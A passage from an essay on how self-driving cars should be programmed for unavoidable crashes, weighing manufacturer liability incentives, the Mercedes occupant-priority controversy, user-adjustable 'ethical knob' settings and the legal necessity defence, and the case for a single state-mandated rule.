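| Pedestrian partly to blame and gets nothing | $200,000 | $0 | Brake |

The decision reverses when the pedestrian's share of the blame passes 60%, though the danger to both people stays the same. The pedestrian's income also affects the decision, because damages usually include lost earnings. If a low-paid pedestrian's injury would cost the company only $700,000, braking would cost $175,000 even under the first rule, and the car would brake. The car has no way to detect a stranger's income, but a company could use the neighbourhood average.

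Casey admits that insurance, bad publicity and uncertainty about how courts will rule complicate the calculation, but thinks they would make the car's behaviour subtler without making it more ethical. On this view, anyone who dislikes the result should change the liability rules, so citizens ultimately decide how the machines behave. That would answer the worry that companies have too much power, if legislators could see how a change in damages alters what the cars do. But legislators can't see this while companies keep their weights private.

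Casey's prediction explains companies' incentives better than it describes what they do. One of Casey's main examples, Tesla tying Autopilot's speed to the legal limit, shows a company following a clear rule rather than pricing injuries. Uber's and Cruise's decisions look more like misjudgements than careful accounting. A company that did put payouts into its planning software would also risk a jury seeing them. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability, whereas Casey predicts that a strictly liable company would build such a car to save money.

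### Mercedes, October 2016

Carmakers also have to please their customers, who ride inside the car. In October 2016 a manager at Mercedes-Benz said its cars would prioritize protecting the people inside.

Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, reported on 5 October that Mercedes would program its Level 4 cars to save their occupants. The journalist had interviewed Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes manager in charge of driver assistance and active safety, at the Paris motor show. Von Hugo said that if you know you can save one person, you should at least do that: "Save the one in the car." He argued that Mercedes could sacrifice the car to spare people outside, but crashes are complicated and it wouldn't know what happened to those people next. He also thought the question would matter less than people believed, and said that 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of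 such situations.

*Car and Driver* ran the story two days later, and it spread quickly. *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) added that the policy would probably make the cars more attractive to buyers. Morris cited a paper in *Science* from earlier that year, in which people approved of cars that save the most lives but mostly said they wouldn't buy one that might endanger their own.

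Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes, responded on 18 October. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the statement. Daimler said that the press had misquoted its manager, that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were "entitled to weigh the value of human lives", and that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany and under similar laws elsewhere. Germany has since adopted a specific rule on occupants. Daimler said that, as a manufacturer, it would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable.

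The claim that von Hugo was misquoted is not very convincing. The company told Jalopnik that some of his words were missing, but when Jalopnik asked *Car and Driver*, the magazine had heard of no problem. Taylor's fuller version supports the headline, because it includes the argument for putting occupants first. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* also included the quotations, though they may come from the same interview. Von Hugo probably did argue for putting occupants first, and Daimler had probably never adopted that as policy.

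Von Hugo's argument was better than the headlines suggested. A carmaker does know more about the people inside its car, who are wearing seat belts in a structure it designed. But that knowledge is often a reason to protect the pedestrian instead. At moderate speeds, the company may be confident that an occupant will survive hitting a wall and that a pedestrian will not survive being hit, so it can save both by choosing the wall. Litigation and Trial defended von Hugo by arguing that in most accidents slowing down and hitting nothing is best for everyone, and that software that pauses to resolve a dilemma may make things worse. That is true of most accidents, but the dispute is about those in which protecting the occupants endangers someone else.

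Jalopnik concluded that Mercedes would suffer whether its cars put occupants or pedestrians first. A luxury brand that protects its owners at pedestrians' expense sounds monstrous, but few people will buy a car that might sacrifice them. Such a company has a commercial reason to favour occupants and another to keep quiet about it, which is easy when the preference is built into a cost function.

### Authority, and pressure from outside

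Millar's objection applies even to a company with no such bias. In the Robohub essay, Millar calls it "paternalism by design" when designers settle a tunnel case on behalf of the person in the car. Being able to program the car doesn't give them the authority to make an end-of-life decision for that person, and Millar would generally leave it to the user. A manufacturer can reply that the occupant shouldn't decide alone because the child's life is also at stake. That is a fair point, but it doesn't give the manufacturer authority over the occupant or the child.

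Defenders of manufacturers can better answer the charge of bias by pointing out that companies also pay for hurting people outside the car. How much they pay depends on the liability rules, as the example above shows. Promises to pay more need careful reading. Taylor reported that Volvo and Audi would take full responsibility for collisions their autonomous cars caused. According to Litigation and Trial, Volvo meant only crashes caused by a flaw in its design, for which it would have been liable anyway.

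Reputation may matter more for robotaxis. The passenger is still the customer, but the company also needs permission to operate from officials who answer to other road users as well as passengers. Cruise lost that permission in California after the San Francisco crash. Harm to animals can also cause trouble for a company. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked Waymo's decision to publish more about how its software makes decisions to several incidents in which pets had died.

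A company can also publish a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough to use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's method. Its criteria take account of how severe a collision could be and whether the car started the conflict or was responding to someone else. Outsiders can criticise such criteria, which they can't do with a weight the company keeps private. But Waymo chose the criteria, and its own staff judge whether the cars meet them.

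### What Waymo says about collisions now

Waymo's recent publications mostly describe how well its cars avoid collisions. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes tests in which another road user creates the danger and the car must take urgent evasive action. In June 2026, Waymo presented ReD (Reference Driver), a computer model of how people try to avoid crashes, which it developed with the Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Waymo uses ReD as a benchmark to compare its software with a careful, competent human driver.

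That standard is demanding, but the result depends heavily on when the comparison begins. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school, causing a minor injury. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* criticised Waymo and its rival Zoox for presenting recent crashes as physically unavoidable. A careful driver near a school responds to the risk before any child appears, usually by slowing down. A comparison that starts when the child runs out omits that decision, which mattered most. The federal road safety regulator has asked whether the car was cautious enough. Manufacturers therefore influence both how their cars respond and how people judge those responses.

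Waymo has been more open about ranking people above animals. David Margines of Waymo said in The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) that when a large animal is in the way, the car prioritizes reducing the risk of human injury. Few people would object to that, but choosing between an occupant and a pedestrian is harder. A benchmark based on a careful driver doesn't settle that choice, because careful drivers may disagree.

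In late 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) took her answer as a willingness to pull the lever in the trolley problem. But a company could accept that a safer fleet will still kill someone and refuse to program a car to hit one person instead of another.

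Crash figures can help show who benefits from a safer fleet, but they need careful interpretation. By September 2026, Waymo was reporting 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle than it would expect from human drivers, and 95% fewer that set one off in its own car. Its passengers seem to have gained more than people in other vehicles. The planner could be favouring occupants, or the difference could come from other drivers running into the back of Waymo's cars, since a rear-end crash is more likely to set off the front airbags of the car behind.

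## The case for letting the user choose

Some people would rather hit a wall than a child, while others would rather save themselves. A car that always protects its occupants, or always spares the child, prevents one of these groups from acting on its preference. Supporters of a personal ethics setting want the people inside the car to decide, because their lives are at stake and the manufacturer's staff are in no danger.

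### Devices that act on someone's behalf

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, developed this argument from the example of an implantable defibrillator, a device in a patient's chest that shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Some patients who are close to death don't want to be resuscitated, but a defibrillator that is still switched on will shock their hearts anyway. Whether the device is on therefore settles a moral question about how the patient dies. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy, meaning that it carries out a moral decision on behalf of whoever set it. In medicine, a proxy is normally a person, such as a relative, who speaks for a patient who can't speak for themselves. The proxy ought to choose what the patient would have wanted.

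Until late in the twentieth century, doctors commonly made such decisions for their patients, a practice now known as paternalism. Today they need informed consent. The patient must be able to understand the decision, have a reasonably full set of options, be free from pressure and be able to change their mind later. Millar wants the same standard for devices. If a hospital sets a defibrillator without explaining what the setting means, the patient hasn't consented to that setting.

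A car in the tunnel case is a moral proxy too. If engineers program it to protect the occupant whenever the car is not legally at fault, it carries out their decision about whether the occupant or the child should live. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the occupant would have made the same choice, because nobody asked the occupant. In the Robohub essay, Millar imagines a very old driver who would always sacrifice herself to save a child, and an animal lover who would steer into the wall to spare a deer. Millar thinks no single answer is right for everyone, so any answer designers impose is arbitrary.

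Millar thinks car designers should judge which settings are serious enough to need the user's input, just as doctors judge which decisions are serious enough to need the patient's consent.

In the medical comparison, respect for autonomy gives occupants a strong claim to choose the wall but a weak claim to choose the child. A patient who refuses resuscitation gives up only their own life, and so does a lone occupant who tells the car to hit the wall. An occupant who tells the car to hit the child is deciding about someone else's life, which medical ethics doesn't allow patients to do. A patient may refuse a kidney transplant but can't order surgeons to take a kidney from an unwilling stranger. Millar answers that the occupant's life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. That gives the occupant a better claim than the manufacturer, but not a better claim than the child, whose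 life is also at risk.

Autonomy also has more than one meaning in a car. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, separates control over driving decisions from the freedom to live as one likes, which often depends on being able to get around. Control is a reason to leave people some of the driving, but the freedom to get around is a reason for full automation, especially for people who can't drive because of a disability. In a fully automated car, users could control the driving only through preferences they set beforehand, and Fossa doubts that this would be enough.

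That doubt may be too strong, since doctors treat an instruction not to resuscitate as the patient's own decision even if the patient wrote it months earlier. But that patient knew roughly what event the instruction would cover, while a car owner who picks a setting has little idea what it will mean for someone on the road months later.

### The Ethical Knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe what a personal ethics setting could look like and how the law might treat it. Their knob has three positions:

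- In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people.
- In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises the number of deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a fixed preference or chooses at random.
- In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers.

The passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for example when a child is on board. The egoistic mode could also cover the passenger's family and others close to them. Contissa and colleagues also see practical advantages, because people may refuse to ride in cars that the law forces to be impartial, and manufacturers who choose the setting themselves will tend to favour the passengers who pay them.

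Three positions are enough only if it is certain who will die. For uncertain cases, the knob moves continuously between 0 and 1. Its position, *x*, is the weight on the passenger's life, and the weight on a third party's life is 1 − *x*. At 0.6, the passenger's life counts for one and a half times as much as the third party's. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and picks the option with the lower score.

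Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a third party. With the knob at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the third party's risk is 0.7 instead, going straight scores only 0.28 and the car goes straight. With equal weights it would still swerve, because 0.25 is less than 0.35.

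The passenger's preference has therefore changed the outcome. The change occurs where the two scores are equal, which is when 0.5*x* = 0.7(1 − *x*). This gives *x* = 0.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.58.

| Weight on the passenger | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.350 | Swerves |
| 0.58 | 0.290 | 0.294 | Swerves |
| 0.59 | 0.295 | 0.287 | Goes straight |
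| 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.280 | Goes straight |

Turning the knob from 0.58 to 0.59 shifts the danger from the passenger to the third party and raises the chance that somebody dies from 50% to 70%. The setting at which the danger shifts depends on the emergency. It is about 0.64 when the third party's risk of death is 90%, so a passenger can't know in advance whether 0.6 will be a selfish setting in practice.

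The result is just as sensitive to the software's estimates. With the knob at 0.6 and the passenger's risk at 0.5, the car swerves if it estimates the third party's risk at 0.76 and goes straight at 0.74. No car is likely to estimate a stranger's chance of dying that precisely in half a second. In close cases, errors in the software may determine who is hurt, whatever the passenger chose.

For groups, the model multiplies each score by the number of people at risk. With four passengers, two third parties and the original probabilities, swerving scores 1.2 and going straight scores 0.72, so the car goes straight. An impartial car would also go straight, but by a narrow margin, since swerving would kill an average of 2 people and going straight 1.8.

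Extreme settings have alarming results. If the weight on the passenger is 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death. If the passenger's life counts 99 times as much as a stranger's, a 2% risk is enough. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to permit. The altruistic extreme is no more sensible, because at a weight of 0 the passenger's death counts for nothing and the car would drive off a cliff to spare a pedestrian a 1% risk.

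Contissa and colleagues designed the knob for unavoidable accidents, but a trajectory planner doesn't sharply separate emergencies from ordinary driving. If the planner used the same weights all the time, an egoistic setting would also make the car pass closer to cyclists whenever a truck was coming the other way. The user would then be choosing how much risk to impose on strangers during every trip. That is more like choosing how carefully to drive, which the law has never left entirely to drivers, than like making an end-of-life decision.

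### Who can plead necessity

The legal part of the argument concerns people who put themselves first. Contissa and colleagues compare a human driver, a programmer and a passenger with a knob in three standard scenarios. In each one, the vehicle will kill one or more pedestrians if it stays on course. The alternative is to swerve and kill either a passer-by or the person inside. This is how they think the law would treat a decision to stay on course:

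| Who dies if the car stays on course, and who if it swerves | Human driver | Programmer | Passenger with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians, or one passer-by | Defensible, because the driver lets people die and does not actively kill | Doubtful, because the programmer deliberately chose more deaths | Not defensible, and the car should minimise deaths whatever the setting |
| One pedestrian, or the person inside | Necessity applies | Depends on whether the country's law extends necessity to people who aren't in danger | Necessity may apply |
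| Several pedestrians, or the person inside | Necessity applies | Not defensible anywhere | Necessity may apply |

The rules on the necessity defence differ between countries. Contissa and colleagues find some common requirements: the danger must be unavoidable and threaten the defendant, the defendant must not have willingly caused it, and the response must be proportionate. A driver about to hit a wall can meet these requirements, even if saving themselves kills several other people. A programmer is not in danger, and it is controversial whether they can plead necessity on a passenger's behalf. Contissa and colleagues think no country would accept the plea if the car killed several people to save one.

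Unlike the programmer, a passenger who sets the knob has their own life at stake in an emergency, so Contissa and colleagues think the passenger may be able to plead necessity. The plea would protect only against criminal punishment, and the passenger might still have to pay compensation. An insurer would probably also charge more for an egoistic setting.

The passenger is in no danger in the case of the passer-by, so the setting makes no difference. A human driver in that case can appeal to the moral distinction between killing and letting die. Contissa and colleagues argue that anyone who decides in advance cannot, because telling a car to go straight is as deliberate as telling it to swerve.

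If they are right, a car could lawfully put its passenger first when the passenger chose the setting, but not when the manufacturer chose it. This would give manufacturers a reason to offer a choice they don't expect anyone to make. A company could ship every car in egoistic mode and have the owner tap a button to confirm, and its legal defence would depend on that tap. Millar's conditions for informed consent would rule this out, but only if a court applied them.

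### A calm choice and a frightened one

Like the programmer, the passenger is calm and in no danger when choosing between the knob's three modes in the driveway. Whether the necessity defence can cover that choice depends on why the law allows the defence.

Lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to escape a fire has a justification, because that was the right thing to do. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint has an excuse, because the clerk broke the law but doesn't deserve blame. Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse for people under overwhelming pressure. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, passengers forced a man off a rope ladder because he was blocking their way to safety. An excuse fits that case well, but it doesn't fit car owners who choose a collision setting from a menu, because they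 aren't under that kind of pressure when they choose.

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio points out that if necessity were only an excuse of this kind, it could never cover harm that someone instructs a machine in advance to do. He thinks necessity can also be a justification, because courts have occasionally approved a killing after careful thought. In 2000, the English Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. Without the operation, both would have died within months. But the conditions were narrow. The weaker twin was endangering her sister, through no fault of her own, and would have died soon anyway, and judges examined the facts and authorised the operation beforehand.

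A pedestrian hit by a car in egoistic mode would usually meet none of these conditions. The pedestrian could have lived for decades, the danger comes from the car, and no judge has considered the case. A closer precedent is the English case of Dudley and Stephens from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed a companion for food because they expected to starve. The court rejected their defence of necessity and convicted them of murder, even though their danger was far more immediate than that of someone adjusting a car. As Contissa and colleagues report, Santoni de Sio concludes that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, and therefore rejects programming cars to minimise deaths.

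The philosopher Geoff Keeling disputes part of this in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*. Santoni de Sio turned to the law hoping that people with different moral principles could agree on its answer, and Keeling argues that the answer doesn't achieve this. Someone who believes in minimising deaths, for example, has little reason to accept a ban on killing one person to save five. Supporters of a knob don't need everyone to agree on one setting, but they still need agreement on which settings to allow.

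Neither kind of defence gives the passenger a special position. If hitting a pedestrian to save the passenger is justified, others may lawfully help bring it about, so the programmer may build it into the car. If the excuse is fear, it covers neither the programmer nor the passenger, because neither was afraid when making the choice. The knob makes a legal difference only if the defence rests instead on the claim that the law can't reasonably expect people, calm or frightened, to give up their lives for strangers. That defence would protect the passenger but not the programmer.

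This is morally attractive, since few people would call someone a murderer for declining to die for a stranger. But a person who turns the knob to egoistic mode goes further by arranging for a machine to kill someone else if the need arises. The judges in Dudley and Stephens also thought that people sometimes have a duty to sacrifice themselves. The defence would also fail whenever the harm was out of proportion to the danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that it would cover a passenger who had a 98% chance of surviving the swerve. A passenger who chose to put their own survival ahead of other people's would be taking a serious legal risk, at least in England.

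### Lin's objections

A personal setting appeals to manufacturers because it might shift the blame onto their customers. In a survey cited by Lin (2014) in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, 44% of respondents also wanted a personal setting, while only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. Lin argues that the manufacturer would still be liable. Lin imagines settings that save rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. A victim could sue the company for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting a customer run it.

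Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, reply that regulators can ban settings like these. They compare a ban to seat belt laws, which restrict people slightly to prevent severe harm. Contissa and colleagues also accept that a manufacturer would be liable for a knob that permits illegal choices.

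A ban on discriminatory settings doesn't fully answer Lin, who also finds it offensive to assume that your own life matters more than those of 20 or 100 strangers. On that view, the egoistic mode should be banned too. Supporters of the knob can point out that the law has long tolerated drivers who save themselves. But Lin also notes that the law does so partly because those drivers have no time to think, and a user choosing a setting has plenty of time.

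Lin goes further and argues that any injury the user foresaw when choosing the setting may count as premeditated, which can be the difference between manslaughter and murder. This seems exaggerated. A user who chooses egoistic mode doesn't want anyone to die. The emergency is also very unlikely. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile ride has about a one in 300,000 chance of ending in one, and few of those crashes would involve a choice between people. Accepting such a small risk of harming others may be reckless, but it usually falls well short of murder. Lin is right, though, that users can't expect the leniency people show towards a reflex.

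The charge of premeditation applies to engineers and legislators as much as to users, because all of them decide in advance. It is a reason to choose carefully, whoever chooses, but it doesn't show that users are the wrong people to do it. Lin suggests that the industry should develop standards, that regulators should step in if it fails, or that the law could limit manufacturers' liability, as it does for vaccine makers.

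Lin's remaining objection is that a setting merely passes a hard moral question to the customer. For Millar, that is the purpose of the setting. A more serious problem is that customers may not understand what they are choosing. A number such as 0.6 means little to most people. Customers could instead be asked how much risk to a stranger they would accept to avoid a 1% risk to themselves, and an answer of 1.5% would correspond to 0.6. That question is clearer, but many people would still have no considered answer.

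### Whether a setting makes someone responsible

Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue that personal settings would also help show who is responsible when a machine hurts someone. They are concerned about responsibility gaps, in which somebody could have prevented a harm but nobody can fairly be blamed for it. In their example, a town has so few thunderstorms that the authorities reasonably decide not to require lightning rods. Lightning then kills people in a building without one. A rod would have saved them, but neither the builder nor the authorities did anything wrong.

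They think driverless cars could produce the same kind of gap. If society lets companies sell cars without considering the ethics of how the cars behave, programmers will have broken no duty and users will have had no control. Software that learns from data makes this worse, because people can't always predict or explain what it does. An ethics setting would be a higher-level command that the learned software must follow. The manufacturer would be responsible for providing the setting, and the user for choosing it.

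However, a mandatory ethics setting would fill the gap just as well, because the legislators who imposed it would be responsible. The argument therefore supports having some deliberate setting, whoever chooses it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues rely on autonomy to argue that users should choose. They regard a road network as resilient if it keeps what people value most even when something goes wrong, and they think it is more resilient if people keep control over decisions about their own lives. This argument has the same weakness as Millar's comparison with medicine, since the decision is also about other people's lives.

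Choosing a setting also makes users responsible only for the outcomes it affects. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so an altruistic setting would probably not have helped her. Yet a company could blame the passenger's choice of setting after any crash, and outsiders would need the car's data to tell whether the setting had affected the outcome. Without that data, letting users choose could make responsibility harder to trace. Requiring companies to disclose the scores behind each emergency manoeuvre would help, because investigators could rerun the calculation with equal weights and see whether the car would have acted differently.

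The argument works better for lower-stakes choices. Soltanzadeh and colleagues also consider settings that reduce emissions, stop the car to let an animal cross, or slow it down so that another vehicle can join a busy road. These settings express a user's values with little burden on anyone else, and they take effect often enough for the user to notice and change them.

### A default that users can adjust

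Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a compromise in which the law mandates a default setting and users have limited control over it. Formosa draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Many people keep the default, so whoever sets it largely determines how the whole fleet behaves, but the minority with strong convictions can still act on them.

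The limits on users' choices matter as much as the default. Suppose a regulator set the default at 0.5 and let users raise the weight on their own lives to no more than 0.6. The car would never impose more than 1.5 units of risk on a stranger to spare its passenger one unit, so users would affect only the cases where the two risks were closer. In the case of the 2% risk, swerving would score 0.012 and going straight 0.4, so the car would swerve and very probably nobody would die.

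A mandated default fits poorly with Millar's view of consent. Millar is wary of defaults because users may never learn what the device will do, and would prefer that users activate certain modes explicitly. But if every new owner had to answer a moral questionnaire before the first drive, many would click through it. A default chosen in public, which users can look up and change, seems better than a hurried answer that only looks like consent.

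There is also a case for letting users lower the weight given to their own lives but not raise it. An adult travelling alone could lower it because the added risk would fall only on them. A contract accepting that risk might well be lawful if the user understood it, though few people may want to sign one. Raising the weight would put more risk on strangers who have not agreed to it. It could also create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone protects themselves and ends up less safe. A one-way setting would keep the part of Millar's argument that the medical comparison supports, but it would disappoint users who want a setting to protect themselves.

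Even altruistic mode needs a restriction. The knob gives all passengers the same weight, so a parent who chose this mode would also put the children in the back seat at greater risk. A sensible rule would return the car to the default unless everyone on board was an adult and had agreed.

### Who the user is

Most of this literature is about people who own the cars they ride in. Waymo and Baidu instead own and maintain fleets of driverless cars, and the passengers who book rides through an app are the ones in danger.

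If the company counts as the user, a personal ethics setting just lets the manufacturer or operator choose. The legal argument for the knob also fails, because a company can't be in danger of injury and so can't plead necessity to save itself. It does have special duties to its passengers. In the American case *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a ship's crew had thrown 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that sailors who weren't needed to handle the boat had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense. But the case involved only crew and passengers, so it gives little guidance on what a carrier may do to a pedestrian.

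If the rider is the user, the setting could be stored in a profile that follows the rider from car to car. That is technically easy, but the consent would be weak. People often hail robotaxis in a hurry for short trips, and one person may book a ride for another. Two riders with different profiles could also share a car, and averaging 0.4 and 0.6 would give them a setting that neither chose. The insurance that Contissa and colleagues expect to discourage selfishness would also work differently. The operator insures the fleet, so it would have to either pass the extra cost on to the rider or absorb it. If it added a surcharge for egoistic mode, it would be openly selling riders protection that puts pedestrians at greater risk. If it absorbed the cost, riders would have no financial reason to choose a less selfish setting.

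Cars without riders also need a rule, because the weight given to a passenger's life doesn't apply to them. The company or a regulator would have to write that rule, even if users chose everything else.

With robot arms, the law mostly treats the employer as the user, though the worker is the one the arm may hit. Millar's argument applies better to these arms than to cars. When one worker shares a space with one arm, the choice between a reflex that stops and one that yields mainly affects that worker, who could reasonably have a say in it. But a worker can't always refuse an employer freely, and courts have grown reluctant to hold that workers accept a danger just by agreeing to do the job. Workers should therefore choose only among reflexes within the force and pressure limits, so that nobody can push them into accepting an arm that moves faster or hits harder than the limits allow.

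## The case for one rule set by the state

Supporters of a mandatory ethics setting want one rule for dilemma cases on the road, with no option for carmakers or passengers to change it. A force limit on robot arms likewise protects workers best when nobody can negotiate it away. In the best-known argument for such a setting, made in 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller try to show that even selfish people would want the law to stop them from choosing a selfish setting.

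### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

Gogoll and Müller think a free choice of ethics settings would trap road users in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, reject the argument but lay out its steps clearly. Suppose there are only two settings, one that puts a car's occupants first and one that minimises total harm. Whatever other people choose, you are safer in a car that puts you first, so selfish people will pick that setting. Other people would accept some risk for the common good, but only if everyone else did. They gradually switch as they notice that they are bearing a risk for the benefit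 of selfish people. Once everyone has switched, each person is in more danger than if everyone had chosen to minimise harm.

A constructed example shows how this works. A car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. You are one of these four people and are equally likely to be any of them. Your risk of death depends on your own car's setting and on everyone else's:

| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passenger |
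|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 0.25 | 1 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 0.75 |

If all cars minimise deaths, you die only if you are the passenger. If all cars protect their passengers, you die only if you are one of the three pedestrians. If only your car protects its passenger, you survive in either role, because your car saves you and other cars sacrifice their passengers to save pedestrians. If every car except yours protects its passenger, you die in either role.

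Whatever other people do, switching your car to protect you cuts your risk by 0.25, which is your chance of being the passenger. But if everyone does this, everyone's risk rises from 0.25 to 0.75. You can't solve the problem by setting a good example, because your choice has no effect on a stranger's car.

Carmakers could similarly agree among themselves to minimise harm, but any company that quietly broke the agreement could protect its customers better than its rivals did. Robotaxi companies would face the same temptation even if riders never saw a setting. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose a standard directly on manufacturers, summed up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" According to Nyholm, they also expect more people to survive if cars coordinate how they crash. Two cars about to collide can avoid each other more easily if each can predict which way the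 other will turn.

The argument assumes that enough people would choose a selfish setting to make the others feel exploited. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. People might choose differently when setting up a real car, but the argument doesn't require everyone to be selfish.

### Unequal chances of being inside the car

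In the example, everyone has a one in four chance of being the passenger. Real people's chances differ, since someone who takes a robotaxi to work every day is more likely to be inside the car than someone who walks everywhere.

If *p* is your chance of being the passenger, your risk is *p* when all cars minimise deaths and 1 − *p* when all cars protect their passenger. The common rule of minimising deaths therefore makes you safer only if *p* is below one half.

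Because each of these emergencies involves one passenger and three pedestrians, *p* must average 0.25 across everyone who might be in one. Fewer than half of them can therefore have a *p* above one half, and most people gain from the rule. But some may lose heavily. Suppose a fifth of people ride nearly everywhere and the rest mostly walk:

| | Chance of being the passenger | Risk if all cars minimise deaths | Risk if all cars protect their passenger |
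|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent riders (20% of people) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Everyone else (80% of people) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The rule still cuts the average risk by two-thirds, but it makes the frequent riders more than five times as likely to die. They do better when every car protects its passenger, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. A government could still defend the rule to them, but not on the grounds that it is in their own interest.

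The argument is stronger with more realistic odds. In the earlier case, swerving has a one in ten chance of injuring the occupant and braking has a one in four chance of injuring the child. If every car minimises expected injuries, it swerves, and your risk is 0.10*p*. If every car protects its occupant, it brakes, and your risk is 0.25(1 − *p*). The common rule is better for you if *p* is below about 0.71. Occupants are often better protected than pedestrians, so even people who ride more than they walk can gain from a rule that sometimes puts them at risk.

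Nobody knows what position they will have in a future accident, so Gogoll and Müller think a rational person should treat every position as equally likely. Hübner and White compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's argument about how a whole society should share out its goods. If a society has *N* positions and you have a 1/*N* chance of each, your expected wellbeing is the sum of everyone's wellbeing divided by *N*, which is the average. A self-interested person would therefore choose the society with the highest average.

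Harsanyi required people to assume equal chances because he was trying to describe a just society. Gogoll and Müller treat equal chances as a fact about accidents, but the chances are not equal for frequent riders, who know they are usually in the car. The assumption works much better as a requirement of fairness, because nobody should write the rules of the road to suit their own position. That is a reasonable demand, but it is a moral one, and Gogoll and Müller set out to make their argument without moral demands.

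### People who were never in danger

Hübner and White also object that the same reasoning would justify the survival lottery, a scheme the philosopher John Harris imagined in 1975. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person for their organs. Each member of the public is more likely to be saved by the lottery than killed by it, so a self-interested person should join, yet most people find the idea appalling.

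Gogoll and Müller could reply that traffic differs from organ failure. Most people who use cars put others at risk and could reasonably accept some risk in return, while a healthy person does nothing to cause a stranger's kidney disease. But that reply doesn't cover someone sitting in a roadside café. If a car could save its two passengers by driving into the café and killing one customer, a rule that minimises deaths would require it to do so.

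Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians. Hübner and White answer that the argument gives no principled way to leave anyone out, because you are as likely as anybody else to be the café customer. They would add special protection for uninvolved parties and keep harm minimisation for people already in danger. A state could write both parts into a mandatory setting, but it would then have to justify protecting the café customer on grounds other than each person's chance of survival.

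### Safer cars that fewer people use

A rule that saves lives in dilemma cases could increase deaths overall if it put people off self-driving cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan raised this possibility in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), because the people they surveyed were reluctant to buy a car that minimises deaths and objected to a law requiring it.

Even a small effect on sales could matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and that a rule to minimise harm would save another 20 people in dilemma cases. If the rule put off 1% of users, about 100 more people would die, five times as many as the rule would save. The rule would save lives on balance only if it put off fewer than one user in 500.

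People have less reason to be put off than the survey suggests. If every self-driving car follows the same rule, the alternative is to drive yourself. At the crash rates reported for Waymo, that would be much more dangerous than riding in a car that might sacrifice you in a very rare emergency. People may also resist a rule less if it distributes risks instead of certain deaths. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that people would accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. But buyers don't always compare probabilities, and headlines about cars programmed to sacrifice their owners would be memorable. A government that imposed such a rule would need to monitor adoption and be willing to change its policy.

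### Why a company may not decide

In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on self-interest. Kirchmair argues that companies and private individuals have no authority to make life-and-death decisions, except in emergencies where their own lives are at stake. That exception doesn't cover programmers or car owners who choose a setting in advance, though supporters of the Ethical Knob would dispute the point about owners. If Kirchmair is right, it doesn't matter whether the frequent rider gains or loses, because riders have no authority to make the choice.

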